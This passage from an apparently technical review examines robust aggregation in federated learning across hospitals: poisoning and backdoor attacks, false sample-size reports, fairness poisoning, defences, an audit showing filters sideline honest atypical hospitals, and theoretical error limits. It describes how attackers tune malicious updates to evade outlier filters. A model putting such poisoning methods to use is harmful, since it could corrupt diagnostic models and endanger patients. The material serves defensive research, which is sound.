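A server could look for near-identical updates, but honest hospitals with the same equipment and similar patients may also send updates that are close together. To copy another hospital's update, the attacker must see it in time. That would be difficult if hospitals encrypt their messages to the server, unless the attacker has access to the server or to that hospital.

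### DISBELIEVE: a test on medical images

*DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack against filters for medical imaging, including DOS. The malicious clients pool their data and train a model to make worse predictions, while limiting how far it moves from the average of their own honest models. They then all send the same result.

Each test had ten clients. The table gives the AUC without an attack and then under DISBELIEVE.

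| Images | Malicious clients | DOS | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 4 | 0.71 → 0.44 | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.43 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 4 | 0.72 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.51 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 3 | 0.81 → 0.50 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.50 |

Joshi and colleagues report that performance fell by up to 28%, but the largest fall in their results is 0.33, for Krum on breast tissue. On chest X-rays, DOS did worse than guessing, so its earlier success against noise and rescaled parameters on the same collection is little evidence that it can withstand a careful attack. The "A Little Is Enough" attack was much weaker on these medical images and never lowered the AUC by more than 0.05.

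The trimmed mean held up well on two of the three collections. One possible reason is that the malicious clients sent identical updates. DOS and Krum judge a client by its distances to the others, and each malicious client was at distance zero from two or three others. Krum's guarantee also did not apply in the tests with four malicious clients, because it requires at least 11 clients in total to tolerate four. The researchers did not test plain averaging, so the results do not show whether these filters were worse than no filter.

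The attackers did not see the honest hospitals' data or models, but they had full access to the records and models of the three or four hospitals they attacked. They used the differences between those hospitals to estimate how far their models could deviate without being filtered out. If the attacked hospitals were much more alike than the rest, the attackers would underestimate this limit. If the attacked hospitals were less alike, the attackers might exceed it and be easier to detect.

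### Backdoors and rare inputs

A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for certain inputs, such as images with a particular mark, but work normally on others. Testing the model's overall accuracy may not reveal the backdoor.

Baruch and colleagues also used small changes to install backdoors, with 12 malicious clients out of 51. The table gives their results on the photographs for a backdoor that responds to a visible pattern.

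| Rule | Accuracy on normal images | Marked images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean variant | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging resisted this backdoor but is not a reliable defence. A stronger version of the attack on handwritten digits made the backdoor work on every marked image under plain averaging, while accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%.

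Karimireddy and colleagues note that when participants' data differ, an attacker can design backdoors around uncommon cases. If only one hospital sees a rare skin cancer, no other hospital's updates will correct a false association that it introduces. The consortium may also have too few test images of that cancer to notice. But the same hospital may be the only source of genuine knowledge about the disease, so excluding it could make the model worse at recognising that cancer.

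Ding, Yang and Huang (2025) designed *FedDLAD* to catch attackers without excluding honest clients. The server first separates trusted from untrusted clients by how well their models connect to their neighbours'. For each parameter, it then reverses the sign of any value outside the usual range. Finally, it readmits the untrusted clients whose updates are closest in direction to the trusted group's average. They report fewer successful backdoors than with earlier defences in tests with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. But for hospitals, reversing an unusual but honest value could be worse than discarding it, because the model would learn the opposite of what that hospital's patients show. The most atypical hospitals would also be the least likely to be readmitted.

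### Attacks on fairness

An attacker can make a model less fair to one group of patients without lowering its overall accuracy. For example, the model might miss more heart disease in women while producing fewer false alarms in men. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) call this fairness poisoning in *Fairis*. They cite an attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which one malicious client increased the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions by up to 90%.

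Their own defence, Fairis, has each client report a score $F_k$ from 0 to 1. This is the gap between groups in the share of true positive cases that the client's model detects, so 0 is perfectly fair. The server weights client $k$ by

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is slightly above 1. With $\eta = 1.01$ and four hospitals, three with scores of 0.1 and one with 0.5, the last hospital's weight is 16% instead of 25%. On Taiwanese credit data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with equal weighting, even though the attacker's accuracy stayed close to normal.

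Fairis relies on clients to report their scores honestly, so an attacker who reports 0 defeats it. Trivedi and colleagues also found that it did not contain attacks when the honest clients were already unfair. They did not test FairTrade, an earlier method which they consider the strongest published baseline against such attacks. A small hospital's score, $F_k$, could be mostly noise. The Swiss heart hospital, for example, has 16 test patients, and the score would compare only the sick ones, divided by group.

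### False sample sizes

FedAvg weights hospitals by their reported number of records, which the server normally accepts without checking. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) shows how an attacker can exploit this by claiming more records than it has. If the Swiss heart hospital reported ten times its real number, its weight would rise from 6% to 40%.

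Filters do not necessarily stop attackers from exaggerating how much data they hold. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, found that rules that weight clients by reported size, including the weighted geometric median, became less accurate as attackers exaggerated more. Rules that ignore size, such as Krum and the coordinate-wise median, were unaffected by false reports but less accurate when nobody was cheating. Capping the reported sizes gave stable results but reduced the influence of honest clients with a lot of data.

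In their solution, FedRA, Yi and colleagues expect updates from larger datasets to be closer together, because more records from the same source give more precise estimates. A client that claims many records must therefore send an update close to the others. This could penalise Barcelona, which has the most records and the most unusual images in the skin-image data.

### Building trust and discrediting others

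An attacker might behave well until the server trusts it. *FIDELIS* (2025) assumes that malicious clients can choose which rounds to attack in, but does not measure how much this helps them.

A detector that uses clients' past behaviour can also fail against coordinated attackers. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), malicious clients sent their updates to a hidden coordinator, which knew the server's defence and adjusted the updates to evade it. Against MUD-HoG, a detector based on clients' past gradients, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. The paper's own defence checks whether each client's new updates are consistent with its earlier ones, then reconstructs a clean model from stored updates. It restored accuracy to about 90%. But an honest hospital's updates may also change abruptly when it buys a new scanner, and a client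 that was malicious from the first round would have no honest history for comparison.

An attacker can also try to get an honest hospital excluded, as in the earlier example where Multi-Krum dropped an honest update and kept the attacker's. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022), a review, describes simulations of systems where participants rate one another and colluding clients give each other perfect scores. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) considers attackers who try to discredit honest participants while exchanging parts of updates with them, and argues that honest participants would learn to refuse such exchanges. This is weak evidence for hospitals, because both works concern special reputation systems and neither measures how often an attacker can get an ordinary filter to exclude an honest hospital.

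### Which attackers are plausible in a hospital network?

Most of these experiments assume that an attacker controls at least a fifth of the clients. In an open network, the attacker can create them. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the cost of adding 378 fake clients to 3,400 real ones at $378, and in its test this lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. A fake hospital would have to pass identity checks and sign a contract, so an attacker would more likely need to take over a real one. One hospital out of six is 17% of the clients, but an attacker who controls only that hospital has no others to coordinate with or to use for estimating the honest range.

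These judgements are based on what each attack requires, not on records of real incidents. It seems plausible that an intruder or employee would tamper with one hospital's updates. Small harmful changes or a backdoor would suit such an attacker best because neither requires access to other hospitals, although the attacker would have to guess the range of honest updates. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker gains little from merely ruining a model, and that doing so alerts the server. A backdoor could be more valuable, for instance to someone who profits from a particular diagnosis.

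Coordinated attacks such as DISBELIEVE seem less likely, unless several hospitals share a weak point. A supplier whose training software runs at many sites could control all of them. An intruder at a medical centre that manages its branches' computers could control the centre and its branches. In the Taiwanese trial, one compromised centre and its branches might make up about a quarter of the clients.

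Attacks that require seeing other hospitals' updates are the least plausible for an outsider. Mimicry requires only the update of the hospital being copied, while the strongest direction-reversing attacks require every honest update. Someone with access to the server could carry out either attack, but could also alter the shared model directly. In most medical projects, nobody would obviously benefit from deliberate fairness poisoning, although biased records could have a similar effect by accident.

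A hospital needs no technical skill to report a false sample size, and it might exaggerate simply to get a model that suits its own patients. This attack is also the easiest to prevent, because a consortium can audit its hospitals' record counts, while an operator of a million phones cannot do the same.

### Defences that look beyond distance

Some newer defences are designed to assess how an update changes a model's behaviour. *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares the intermediate outputs of clients' models instead of the distances between their parameters, and reports more consistent protection. This could help honest hospitals that train differently, because two models can have quite different parameters and still process an image in much the same way.

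*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses training that deliberately gives more influence to clients the model serves badly. Each client multiplies its update by its loss, so an honest hospital with unusual patients may send a very large update, and size alone cannot show whether a client is honest. FUSE uses 20 trusted labelled examples per class to calculate how each class would change the model. It first removes implausibly large updates, then those that do not fit any mixture of these class effects.

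The researchers tested seven attacks with ten honest and four malicious clients in each round. On photographs, FUSE's accuracy under the worst attack was 74%, compared with 44% for the best earlier method and 13% for the trimmed mean. Across four datasets, FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of updates from honest clients with high losses. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, unfiltered averaging again did better than some filters, with 63% accuracy compared with 39% for the trimmed mean and 22% for Krum. But its accuracy fell to about 14% when attackers sent random noise.

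FUSE's guarantees assume that clients differ only in their mix of classes, so that a melanoma produces the same kind of update at every hospital. If one hospital's scanner makes melanomas look different, that hospital's honest update may not fit any mixture of the trusted examples, and the server may reject it.

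## When does a filter exclude an honest hospital?

An outlier filter can exclude an honest hospital even when nobody is attacking. Most filters keep their result close to the densest group of updates. If only one hospital treats a rare disease or serves a particular population, no other hospital sends similar updates. Its updates therefore fall outside the densest group, and the server discounts them in every round.

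### Why the loss of influence lasts

An unlucky batch of records can push any hospital's update away from the others for one round. Over many rounds, these chance losses of influence roughly even out, but an atypical hospital's losses add up. Suppose the six numbers from the earlier example (0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 4.0) are now the values of one parameter that best suit each hospital's patients, and that 4.0 belongs to an honest specialist hospital. If all the losses have the same curvature and each hospital takes one step per round, hospital $i$ sends

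$$\Delta_i = \eta\,(\theta_i^* - \theta)$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is its own best value and $\theta$ is the current one. With plain averaging, training settles at 1.52, the mean of the six best values. With the median, it settles at 1.05. Krum's scores depend only on the differences between updates, which never change here, so the server would use the second hospital's update in every round and the model would settle at 0.9. The other five hospitals would contribute nothing.

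Under the median, the specialist's update also becomes more unusual as training goes on. If $\theta$ starts at 0, the specialist's first update is 2.9 times as long as the next longest. By the time the model reaches 1.05, the other hospitals have little left to correct, and the ratio is 8.4. With plain averaging, it ends at 3.0. Someone watching the updates might mistake the rising ratio for a sign of an attack, when the server's use of the median caused it.

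With a rare disease, the model may fail to learn a parameter at all. Suppose a logistic regression includes a marker that occurs in patients at only one of six hospitals. The marker is always zero at the other five, so the gradient for its coefficient is zero there. If the first hospital sends 1, the mean of the six values is 0.17, but the median and the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ are both 0. If a second hospital has such patients and also sends 1, the trimmed mean rises to 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the plain mean. The median stays at 0 until half of the hospitals have such patients.

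*Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a diagram of model parameters. Participants with ordinary data form a cluster, while participants with unique data and malicious participants both lie far from it. A server that uses Krum or a similar rule keeps the cluster and drops everyone else. The diagram is a sketch, not a plot of measured data, and it leaves out attackers who stay close to the cluster, such as those in the DISBELIEVE tests.

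### Minority groups of patients

Filters may also reduce what a model learns about minority groups. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), Touat and Bouchenak showed in 2023 that well-known robust methods could filter out honest clients whose data were statistically rare, which particularly affected minority groups.

Touat and Bouchenak used two US survey datasets. With Adult, which comes from a 1994 census survey, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. With MEPS, it predicts how much people use medical facilities. Their result shows that filters can exclude honest minorities, but because neither dataset is naturally divided by hospital, it doesn't show how often this would happen in a medical consortium.

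*Fairness in Federated Learning*, a 2025 review, cites Touat and Bouchenak for the same point, so it adds no independent evidence. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) reports separate tests in which three robust training methods introduced unfairness.

A minority group of patients is different from an atypical hospital. Salazar and colleagues point out that one client, such as a hospital, may hold records from several groups. If every hospital has the same small proportion of minority patients, no hospital's update will stand out because of them. But if most of these patients attend one hospital, a filter that excludes that hospital also removes most of what the model could learn about them.

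Tests of filters can easily miss this harm because many use one common test set. *RAB2-DEF* (2024) observes that existing defences focus on attacks and performance but neglect fairness to clients with poor-quality data.

### An audit of three medical consortia

The fullest evidence on medical data comes from Malkani, whose preprint has not been peer reviewed. Malkani compared plain averaging with seven filters: the median, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, geometric median and centred clipping. The tests used FLamby's heart-disease, breast-cancer and skin-lesion datasets, which have four, six and six clients respectively. They included versions that treat clients equally and versions that weight them by number of records.

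The audit includes 54,214 training runs. Malkani ruled out another 30,130 combinations because the rule needed more clients than the consortium had. Every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. Picking attackers at random could have hidden differences between hospitals among the random variation between runs. Malkani ran most configurations 20 times, each with a different random seed.

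In other runs, every client was honest but the server still assumed that one was bad. These runs show what a consortium loses by using a filter that it turns out not to need.

All the models were linear. Malkani trained a logistic regression on the heart data and a linear survival model on the breast cancer data. For the skin images, a network already trained on everyday photographs supplied fixed features, and the hospitals trained only a final layer. This made thousands of runs practical but lowered accuracy. Plain averaging scored about 50% to 55% on the skin images, compared with 61.5% when Malkani trained the whole network using FLamby's own code. A full network has millions of parameters, and training one might change which hospital sends the most distant updates.

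The results are more credible because Malkani chose the training settings without using the test data and set the rules for choosing them before running the main experiments, although two of these rules needed amending. The code also reproduced FLamby's published heart-disease results for all five original random seeds.

### Rules that need more hospitals

With four hospitals, one of them bad, the minimum sizes described earlier rule out Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The trimmed mean is the same as the median here, so the choice is between the median, geometric median and centred clipping. If two of the four are bad, no rule works. With six hospitals, only Bulyan is ruled out if one is bad. If two are bad, Krum and Multi-Krum are ruled out as well.

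A rule's minimum number of participants is only one condition of its guarantee, and meeting it doesn't ensure that the rule handles honest hospitals well when they differ from one another. Six clients meet Krum's minimum for tolerating one bad client, yet Krum performed far worse than any other rule when all six were honest.

### Who loses influence when nobody attacks

Malkani measured which clients lose influence by dividing each client's actual share of the combined update by the share it would have in an average. A value of 1 means the rule leaves the client's influence unchanged, and 0 means the server ignores it. The table shows the model's score under each unweighted rule, followed by the client with the least influence. The heart scores are accuracy. The breast-cancer scores are the C-index, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and is 50 for guessing. The skin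 scores are balanced accuracy, which counts each lesion class equally.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8; Switzerland 0.49 | 79.2; US South 0.64 | 44.3; Barcelona 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8; Switzerland 0.49 | 80.5; US South 0.80 | 46.5; Barcelona 0.63 |
| Krum | Unavailable | 69.0; US South 0.00 | 23.2; Barcelona 0.00 |
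| Multi-Krum | Unavailable | 81.2; US West 0.58 | 48.0; Queensland 0.00 |
| Geometric median | 70.1; Switzerland 0.66 | 79.7; US West 0.40 | 44.2; Barcelona 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4; Switzerland 0.64 | 81.9; US West 0.87 | 49.4; Barcelona 0.83 |

For the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, clients with more distant updates tended to have less influence on all three datasets, with rank correlations between −0.49 and −1.00. Size does not explain who loses influence, since its correlation with influence was positive on the heart data and negative on the other two datasets. The smallest hospital lost the most influence on the heart data, while on the skin images it was usually the largest client.

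These correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because each covers only four or six clients. With four hospitals, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. Some of the link with distance also follows directly from the formulas. For example, the geometric median weights each client in inverse proportion to its distance. The audit is more useful for showing which real clients send the distant updates.

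Barcelona's low influence fits Cyffers and colleagues' finding that its images differ most from the others. The way FLamby divides the data probably strengthens the effect. It treats Vienna's three cameras as three clients, so under an unweighted rule Vienna has three of the six votes and Barcelona has one, although Barcelona holds more than half of the records.

On the skin images, Krum scored 23.2, which is closer to the 12.5 expected from guessing than to the plain mean's 49.6. The server used only one client's update in each round and essentially never chose Barcelona's. Malkani notes that several centres have no images of some rare lesion types. An update from such a centre would teach the model to stop predicting those types, and under Krum no other hospital's update would correct this in the same round. On the breast-cancer data, Krum gave Canada, with only 40 training patients, 4.4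 times its equal share, or about 73% of the total influence.

On the skin images, Multi-Krum excluded Queensland completely, yet its average score was only 1.6 points below the plain mean's. The worst-served client's score fell from 43.8 to 36.8. A consortium that looked only at the average could easily conclude that Multi-Krum offers protection with little loss of performance.

Some clients gained from the filters. The median and geometric median gave Vienna's Heine camera, the smallest skin client, about 1.6 times its equal share of influence. The model's accuracy on that camera's 88 test images was 91.3% under the geometric median and 76.6% under the plain mean. The test set is small, but a gain is plausible because the model moved towards a group of clients that included the Heine camera and away from Barcelona.

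An atypical hospital can also lose influence without obvious harm to patients. On the heart data, the median halved Switzerland's influence, yet average accuracy rose by 1.9 points and the worst-served hospital's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. Switzerland's accuracy must therefore have been at least 69.8%. It may still have been higher under the plain mean, but a small change would be hard to detect with 16 test patients.

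Centred clipping did almost no harm on any of the datasets, at least with the radius Malkani chose. It shortens a distant update rather than removing it, so Barcelona kept 83% of its equal share of influence.

### When size gives one hospital control

One response to Barcelona's loss of influence is to weight each client by its number of records, as FedAvg does. When all clients were honest, this raised the plain mean's score by 3.4 points on the heart data, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin images. But the lowest accuracy at any hospital in the heart data fell from 66.6% (Hungary) to 63.0% (Long Beach).

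Weights inside a filter can have a much larger effect. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter, adds up their shares of the records in that order, and takes the value at which the total reaches half. Barcelona has 53.4% of the skin-image records, so the total always reaches half when Barcelona's share is added, wherever its value comes in the order. This holds for every parameter, so the combined update is exactly Barcelona's.

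The same is true of the weighted geometric median. Moving the result a distance $t$ away from Barcelona's update increases Barcelona's term in the sum of weighted distances by $0.534t$. The other clients' terms can shrink by at most $0.466t$ in total, so any move makes the sum larger.

Malkani calls this a dictatorship. In the runs without attackers, the other five skin clients had between 0.00 and 0.01 of their normal influence. Switching from the weighted plain mean to the weighted median lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% at the Vienna MoleMax client and from 48.8% to 33.5% at New York. The overall score fell from 54.8 to 48.9, still above the unweighted median's 44.3. More than half of the test images come from Barcelona, so the overall score partly hides the harm to the other clients.

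A small hospital can lose all its influence even when no single hospital has control. On the heart data, Switzerland had zero influence under the weighted median because of how the records were divided among the hospitals, not because its patients were unusual. Any two of the three larger hospitals have more than half of the records, and none of the three reaches half even when Switzerland's records are added to its own. The weighted median is therefore always the ordinary median of the three larger hospitals' values, whatever Switzerland sends. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell to 58.8%.

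A hospital can also gain complete control of a weighted median when another drops out, for example because of a computer failure, and keep it until that hospital returns. If Cleveland drops out, Hungary has 59.9% of the remaining records. If Hungary drops out, Cleveland has 63.4%. Switzerland could also take control by claiming 457 training records instead of 30.

When Barcelona attacked, the weighted median and geometric median both returned its malicious update unchanged. Under the weighted median, accuracy fell to about 12% in each kind of attack in this comparison, no better than guessing. Weighted centred clipping also failed, because it slows the attacker but cannot stop it. If every update lies beyond the radius $\tau$, Barcelona pulls the result towards itself by $0.534\tau$ per step, and the honest clients can pull it back by at most $0.466\tau$.

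Attacks by clients other than Barcelona had no effect on the weighted median. In tests with two attackers, the average change was zero when Barcelona was not one of them. A consortium that tested only such attacks would conclude that the filter was perfectly robust, even though the server was ignoring every client except Barcelona.

The server is safer if it counts clients equally when selecting updates and applies the weights afterwards. In the weighted versions of the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, the server removes values or clients regardless of client size, then weights those that remain. Barcelona's attacks did only 3.0 and 1.7 points of damage under these two rules. But the server can still remove an honest Barcelona before its weight has any effect.

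### Lost data and attack damage

When a large hospital becomes malicious, the consortium also loses its honest contribution. A simple comparison of scores before and after the attack combines the two losses. Malkani separated them by repeating each experiment with the attacking hospital absent:

$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = (M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{clean}}) + (M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{control}})$$

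Here $M$ is the model's score and "control" is the run with the hospital absent. The first difference on the right is the effect of losing the hospital's honest data, and the second is the additional damage from its malicious updates. In the control runs, the software still drew random batches for the absent hospital but did not train on them. This kept the other hospitals' batches the same in all three runs, so chance differences in their training did not distort the comparison.

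The attackers reversed labels, reversed the sign of their update, sent random noise, or sent an update opposed to the honest average. Malkani left the "A Little Is Enough" attack out of this comparison because the simulated attacker started from an average that included its own honest update. The attack would therefore have reintroduced some of the data that was supposed to be missing, which could distort the result by up to 24.9 points.

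The table shows how the score changes when the largest client attacks. In each cell, the first number is the effect of losing that client's data and the second is the effect of the attack.

| Rule | Heart: Cleveland | Breast cancer: US Northeast | Skin: Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −8.2 / −7.2 | −3.8 / −18.8 | −10.6 / −8.5 |
| Plain mean, weighted | −1.9 / −15.7 | −3.5 / −25.8 | −15.9 / −17.6 |
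| Median | −19.1 / +0.3 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −7.5 / −3.8 |
| Median, weighted | −4.5 / −4.3 | −4.7 / −7.9 | −11.4 / −25.1 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 / −1.4 | −6.2 / −6.9 | −7.7 / −3.3 |
| Geometric median, weighted | −5.3 / −9.0 | −2.5 / −14.5 | −14.6 / −19.5 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 / −1.2 | −3.7 / −8.7 | −10.4 / −2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | −3.1 / −11.1 | −3.5 / −14.1 | −15.6 / −16.1 |

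Under the unweighted median, Barcelona's attack lowered the score by 11.3 points, but 7.5 of those points came from losing Barcelona's honest data. Without the control, a consortium might conclude that the median had failed. On the heart data, the median did no worse when Cleveland was malicious than when Cleveland was left out.

The heart results suggest that the first kind of loss can be avoided, although Malkani describes it as unavoidable. Without Cleveland, performance fell by 19.1 points under the median but only 1.9 under the weighted mean, even though the same records were missing. The other hospitals' data were evidently enough to train a good model under a suitable rule. The median may have done worse because Switzerland became one of only three equally weighted clients, so its unusual patients had more effect on the result. The control therefore measures how well a rule works with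 a smaller consortium as well as how much the missing data contributed.

Malkani advises consortia to keep size weights out of the filtering step. The skin and breast-cancer results support this. Weighting roughly doubled the damage from the US Northeast's attacks under the median and the geometric median, even though that region has only 28.6% of the breast-cancer records. On the heart data, however, weighting helped. Averaged across all attackers and attacks, the weighted median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 4.6 to 4.9 points, while the unweighted versions lost 6.0 to 8.4. Weighting seems most dangerous when one client has, or could easily gain, more than half of the records.

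Malkani prefers unweighted centred clipping as a compromise because it reduces performance only slightly when there are no attackers and limited the damage from an attack by the largest client to 2.9 points on the heart and skin data. On the breast cancer data, however, such an attack did 8.7 points of damage, compared with 3.6 when using the median.

An attack can restore an honest hospital's influence. Under Multi-Krum, the skin model scored 2.0 points higher when Barcelona was malicious than when Barcelona was absent. The server was set to assume one attacker, so it always dropped one client, even when all the hospitals were honest. In that case it dropped Queensland. When Barcelona sent a conspicuously malicious update, the server dropped Barcelona instead, and Queensland's data could contribute to the model.

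### Whether the filters were worth their cost

The unweighted mean lost 6.6 points on the heart data, 8.8 on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin images, averaged over every possible single attacker. Unweighted filters reduced the loss to between 1.5 and 2.9 points on breast cancer and between 2.2 and 5.5 on skin images. They made little difference on the heart data, where the median, geometric median and centred clipping finished between 64.1% and 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for the unweighted mean.

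On skin images, the median scored 5.3 points below the plain mean when nobody attacked. If an attack then lowered its score by 2.2 to 5.5 points, it finished within about two points of the plain mean under attack, above or below. A consortium would therefore gain little from the median in an average attack and would lose more than five points whenever there was no attack. Centred clipping avoids most of that loss because it scored almost the same as the plain mean when nobody attacked.

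### An attack that stays within the normal range

An average over all patients can also hide an attack that harms one hospital. Malkani tested a version of "A Little Is Enough" in which the attacker sets each parameter one standard deviation below the mean of the honest updates. Malkani fixed this distance because the attack's standard formula assumes larger groups. With four or six clients and one attacker, the formula gives a distance of zero, so the attacker would send the exact mean and do no harm.

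On the heart data, this was the mildest attack on average. With the unweighted mean, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital changed by 0.3 points, less than the margin of error. It fell by 9.5 points with the median, 10.0 with the weighted median and 8.6 with the geometric median.

A small example shows why the median is more vulnerable. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker sends 0.18, one standard deviation below their mean. The plain mean falls from 1 to 0.80, but the median falls from 1 to 0.59. With four hospitals, the median is the average of the middle two values, and one of those is now the attacker's. The hospital that sent 2 was already above the median, and the result is now even further from what its patients need.

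On the breast-cancer data, the attack similarly raised the overall score for every rule while the worst-served region's score fell by 2.9 to 8.8 points. Malkani treats the regional figures cautiously because the test sets contain only 32 deaths, four of them in the US South. The heart result is more reliable because the data include more outcomes, but it still comes from four hospitals and one simple model.

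### What an excluded hospital loses

If the server discards a hospital's updates in every round, the hospital receives much the same model as it would if it had never joined. The runs with one hospital absent therefore show roughly how much a hospital would lose by being excluded completely. Malkani tested the model from each run on the absent hospital's patients and compared the result with that of the model trained with the hospital's participation.

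The largest loss on the heart data was 34.4 percentage points, for Hungary under the weighted trimmed mean, and the largest on skin images was 42.0 points. On breast cancer, it was 14.9 points for Europe, but Europe's test set has only two deaths. Under 11 of the 13 rule variants, the US South did better when it was absent, but Malkani declines to interpret this because the region has so few deaths.

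These are the worst cases, and they overstate what a hospital would lose by leaving. A hospital outside the federation could train a model on its own records. Barcelona could probably train a useful one with its 9,930 training images, but Switzerland would find it much harder with 30 patients. An excluded hospital could also compare its own model with the shared one and use whichever worked better for its patients.

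Under the weighted median and geometric median, the five smaller skin clients lost 0.0 to 0.7 points when they stayed out, because Barcelona already determined the whole model. They could have skipped training and received practically the same model.

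## Can any rule tell an unusual hospital from an attacker?

No rule can always tell an unusual hospital from an attacker if the server knows only what the hospitals send. A better filter may make fewer mistakes, but some error is unavoidable, and it grows with the differences between honest hospitals. An example with three hospitals and one parameter shows why.

### Three hospitals, one of them bad

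Suppose the three hospitals' losses are

$$F_1(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2, \qquad F_2(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad F_3(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

The first hospital's records favour $\theta = z$, and the other two hospitals' records favour $\theta = 0$. One hospital is bad, but the server has no information about which one. The bad hospital follows the training procedure exactly, using invented records that produce the loss shown above.

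If the third hospital is bad, the average loss of the first two, honest hospitals is lowest at $z/2$. If the first hospital is bad, the honest hospitals' average loss is lowest at 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must produce the same model. Since these two optima are $z/2$ apart, any model is at least $z/4$ away from one of them. The safest choice is $\theta = z/4$, which leaves the honest hospitals' average loss $z^2/32$ above its minimum in either case.

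The median settles at 0, which is correct if the first hospital is an attacker but off by $z/2$ if it is an honest specialist. The plain mean settles at $z/3$, which is off by $z/3$ if the hospital is an attacker and by $z/6$ if it is a specialist. The mean does reasonably well here only because the attacker sends plausible updates, and an attacker could send extreme ones instead.

Watching the hospitals for longer would not help, because the bad hospital can use the same invented records in every round. Adding more patients would not help either, because the example has no sampling error. Even a server that could read every record would face the same choice if it could not recognise invented ones.

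### How theorists measure the differences

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much honest hospitals can differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure this with $(G, B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $H$ be the set of honest hospitals and $F_H$ their average loss. The condition is that, for every model $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2$$

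The left side is the variance of the honest hospitals' gradients. At the honest hospitals' optimum, their average gradient is zero, so $G^2$ alone limits the variance. $B$ sets how much this limit rises as the model moves away from the optimum and the average gradient grows.

Earlier theory generally used only $G$, which amounts to setting $B = 0$. Allouah and colleagues show that even simple linear regression can violate that condition. The two hospitals in the earlier client drift example, whose losses were $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $\frac{4}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, also violate it. The difference between their gradients grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from the optimum, so no value of $G$ is large enough by itself, but $G = 1$ is sufficient when $B = 1$. Hospitals whose losses have different curvatures need a positive $B$, even if they agree closely near the optimum.

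In the three-hospital example, suppose the third hospital is bad. The gradients of the first two always differ by $z$, so $G = z/2$ and $B = 0$. The unavoidable excess loss of $z^2/32$ therefore equals $G^2/8$.

### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every training algorithm, whatever filter it uses. They assume that the honest hospitals' average loss is smooth and has curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere. An algorithm can guarantee an average honest loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum only if

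$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2)f} \cdot G^2$$

The first condition gives the breakdown point, the fraction of bad hospitals at which no guarantee is possible. It is a half when $B = 0$, a third when $B^2 = 1$ and a fifth when $B^2 = 3$. Below that point, the second condition gives the minimum error. With $n = 3$, $f = 1$, $B = 0$ and $\mu = 1$, this minimum is $G^2/8$, which is exactly the error in the three-hospital example.

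The table shows the largest permitted $B^2$ and the factor $f/(n - (2 + B^2)f)$ that multiplies $G^2$ in the minimum error.

| Consortium | $B^2$ must be below | Factor at $B^2 = 0$ | Factor at $B^2 = 1$ | Factor at $B^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, 1 bad | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No guarantee |
| 6 hospitals, 1 bad | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 6 hospitals, 2 bad | 1 | 1.00 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
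| 16 hospitals, 1 bad | 14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 16 hospitals, 4 bad | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No guarantee |

For six hospitals with one bad, the factor rises from 1/4 to 1 as $B^2$ rises from 0 to 3, and it grows without bound as $B^2$ approaches 4. Adding hospitals helps only if the share of bad ones falls. Sixteen hospitals with four bad are no safer than four with one bad, which matters if a single intruder could control a medical centre and all its branches.

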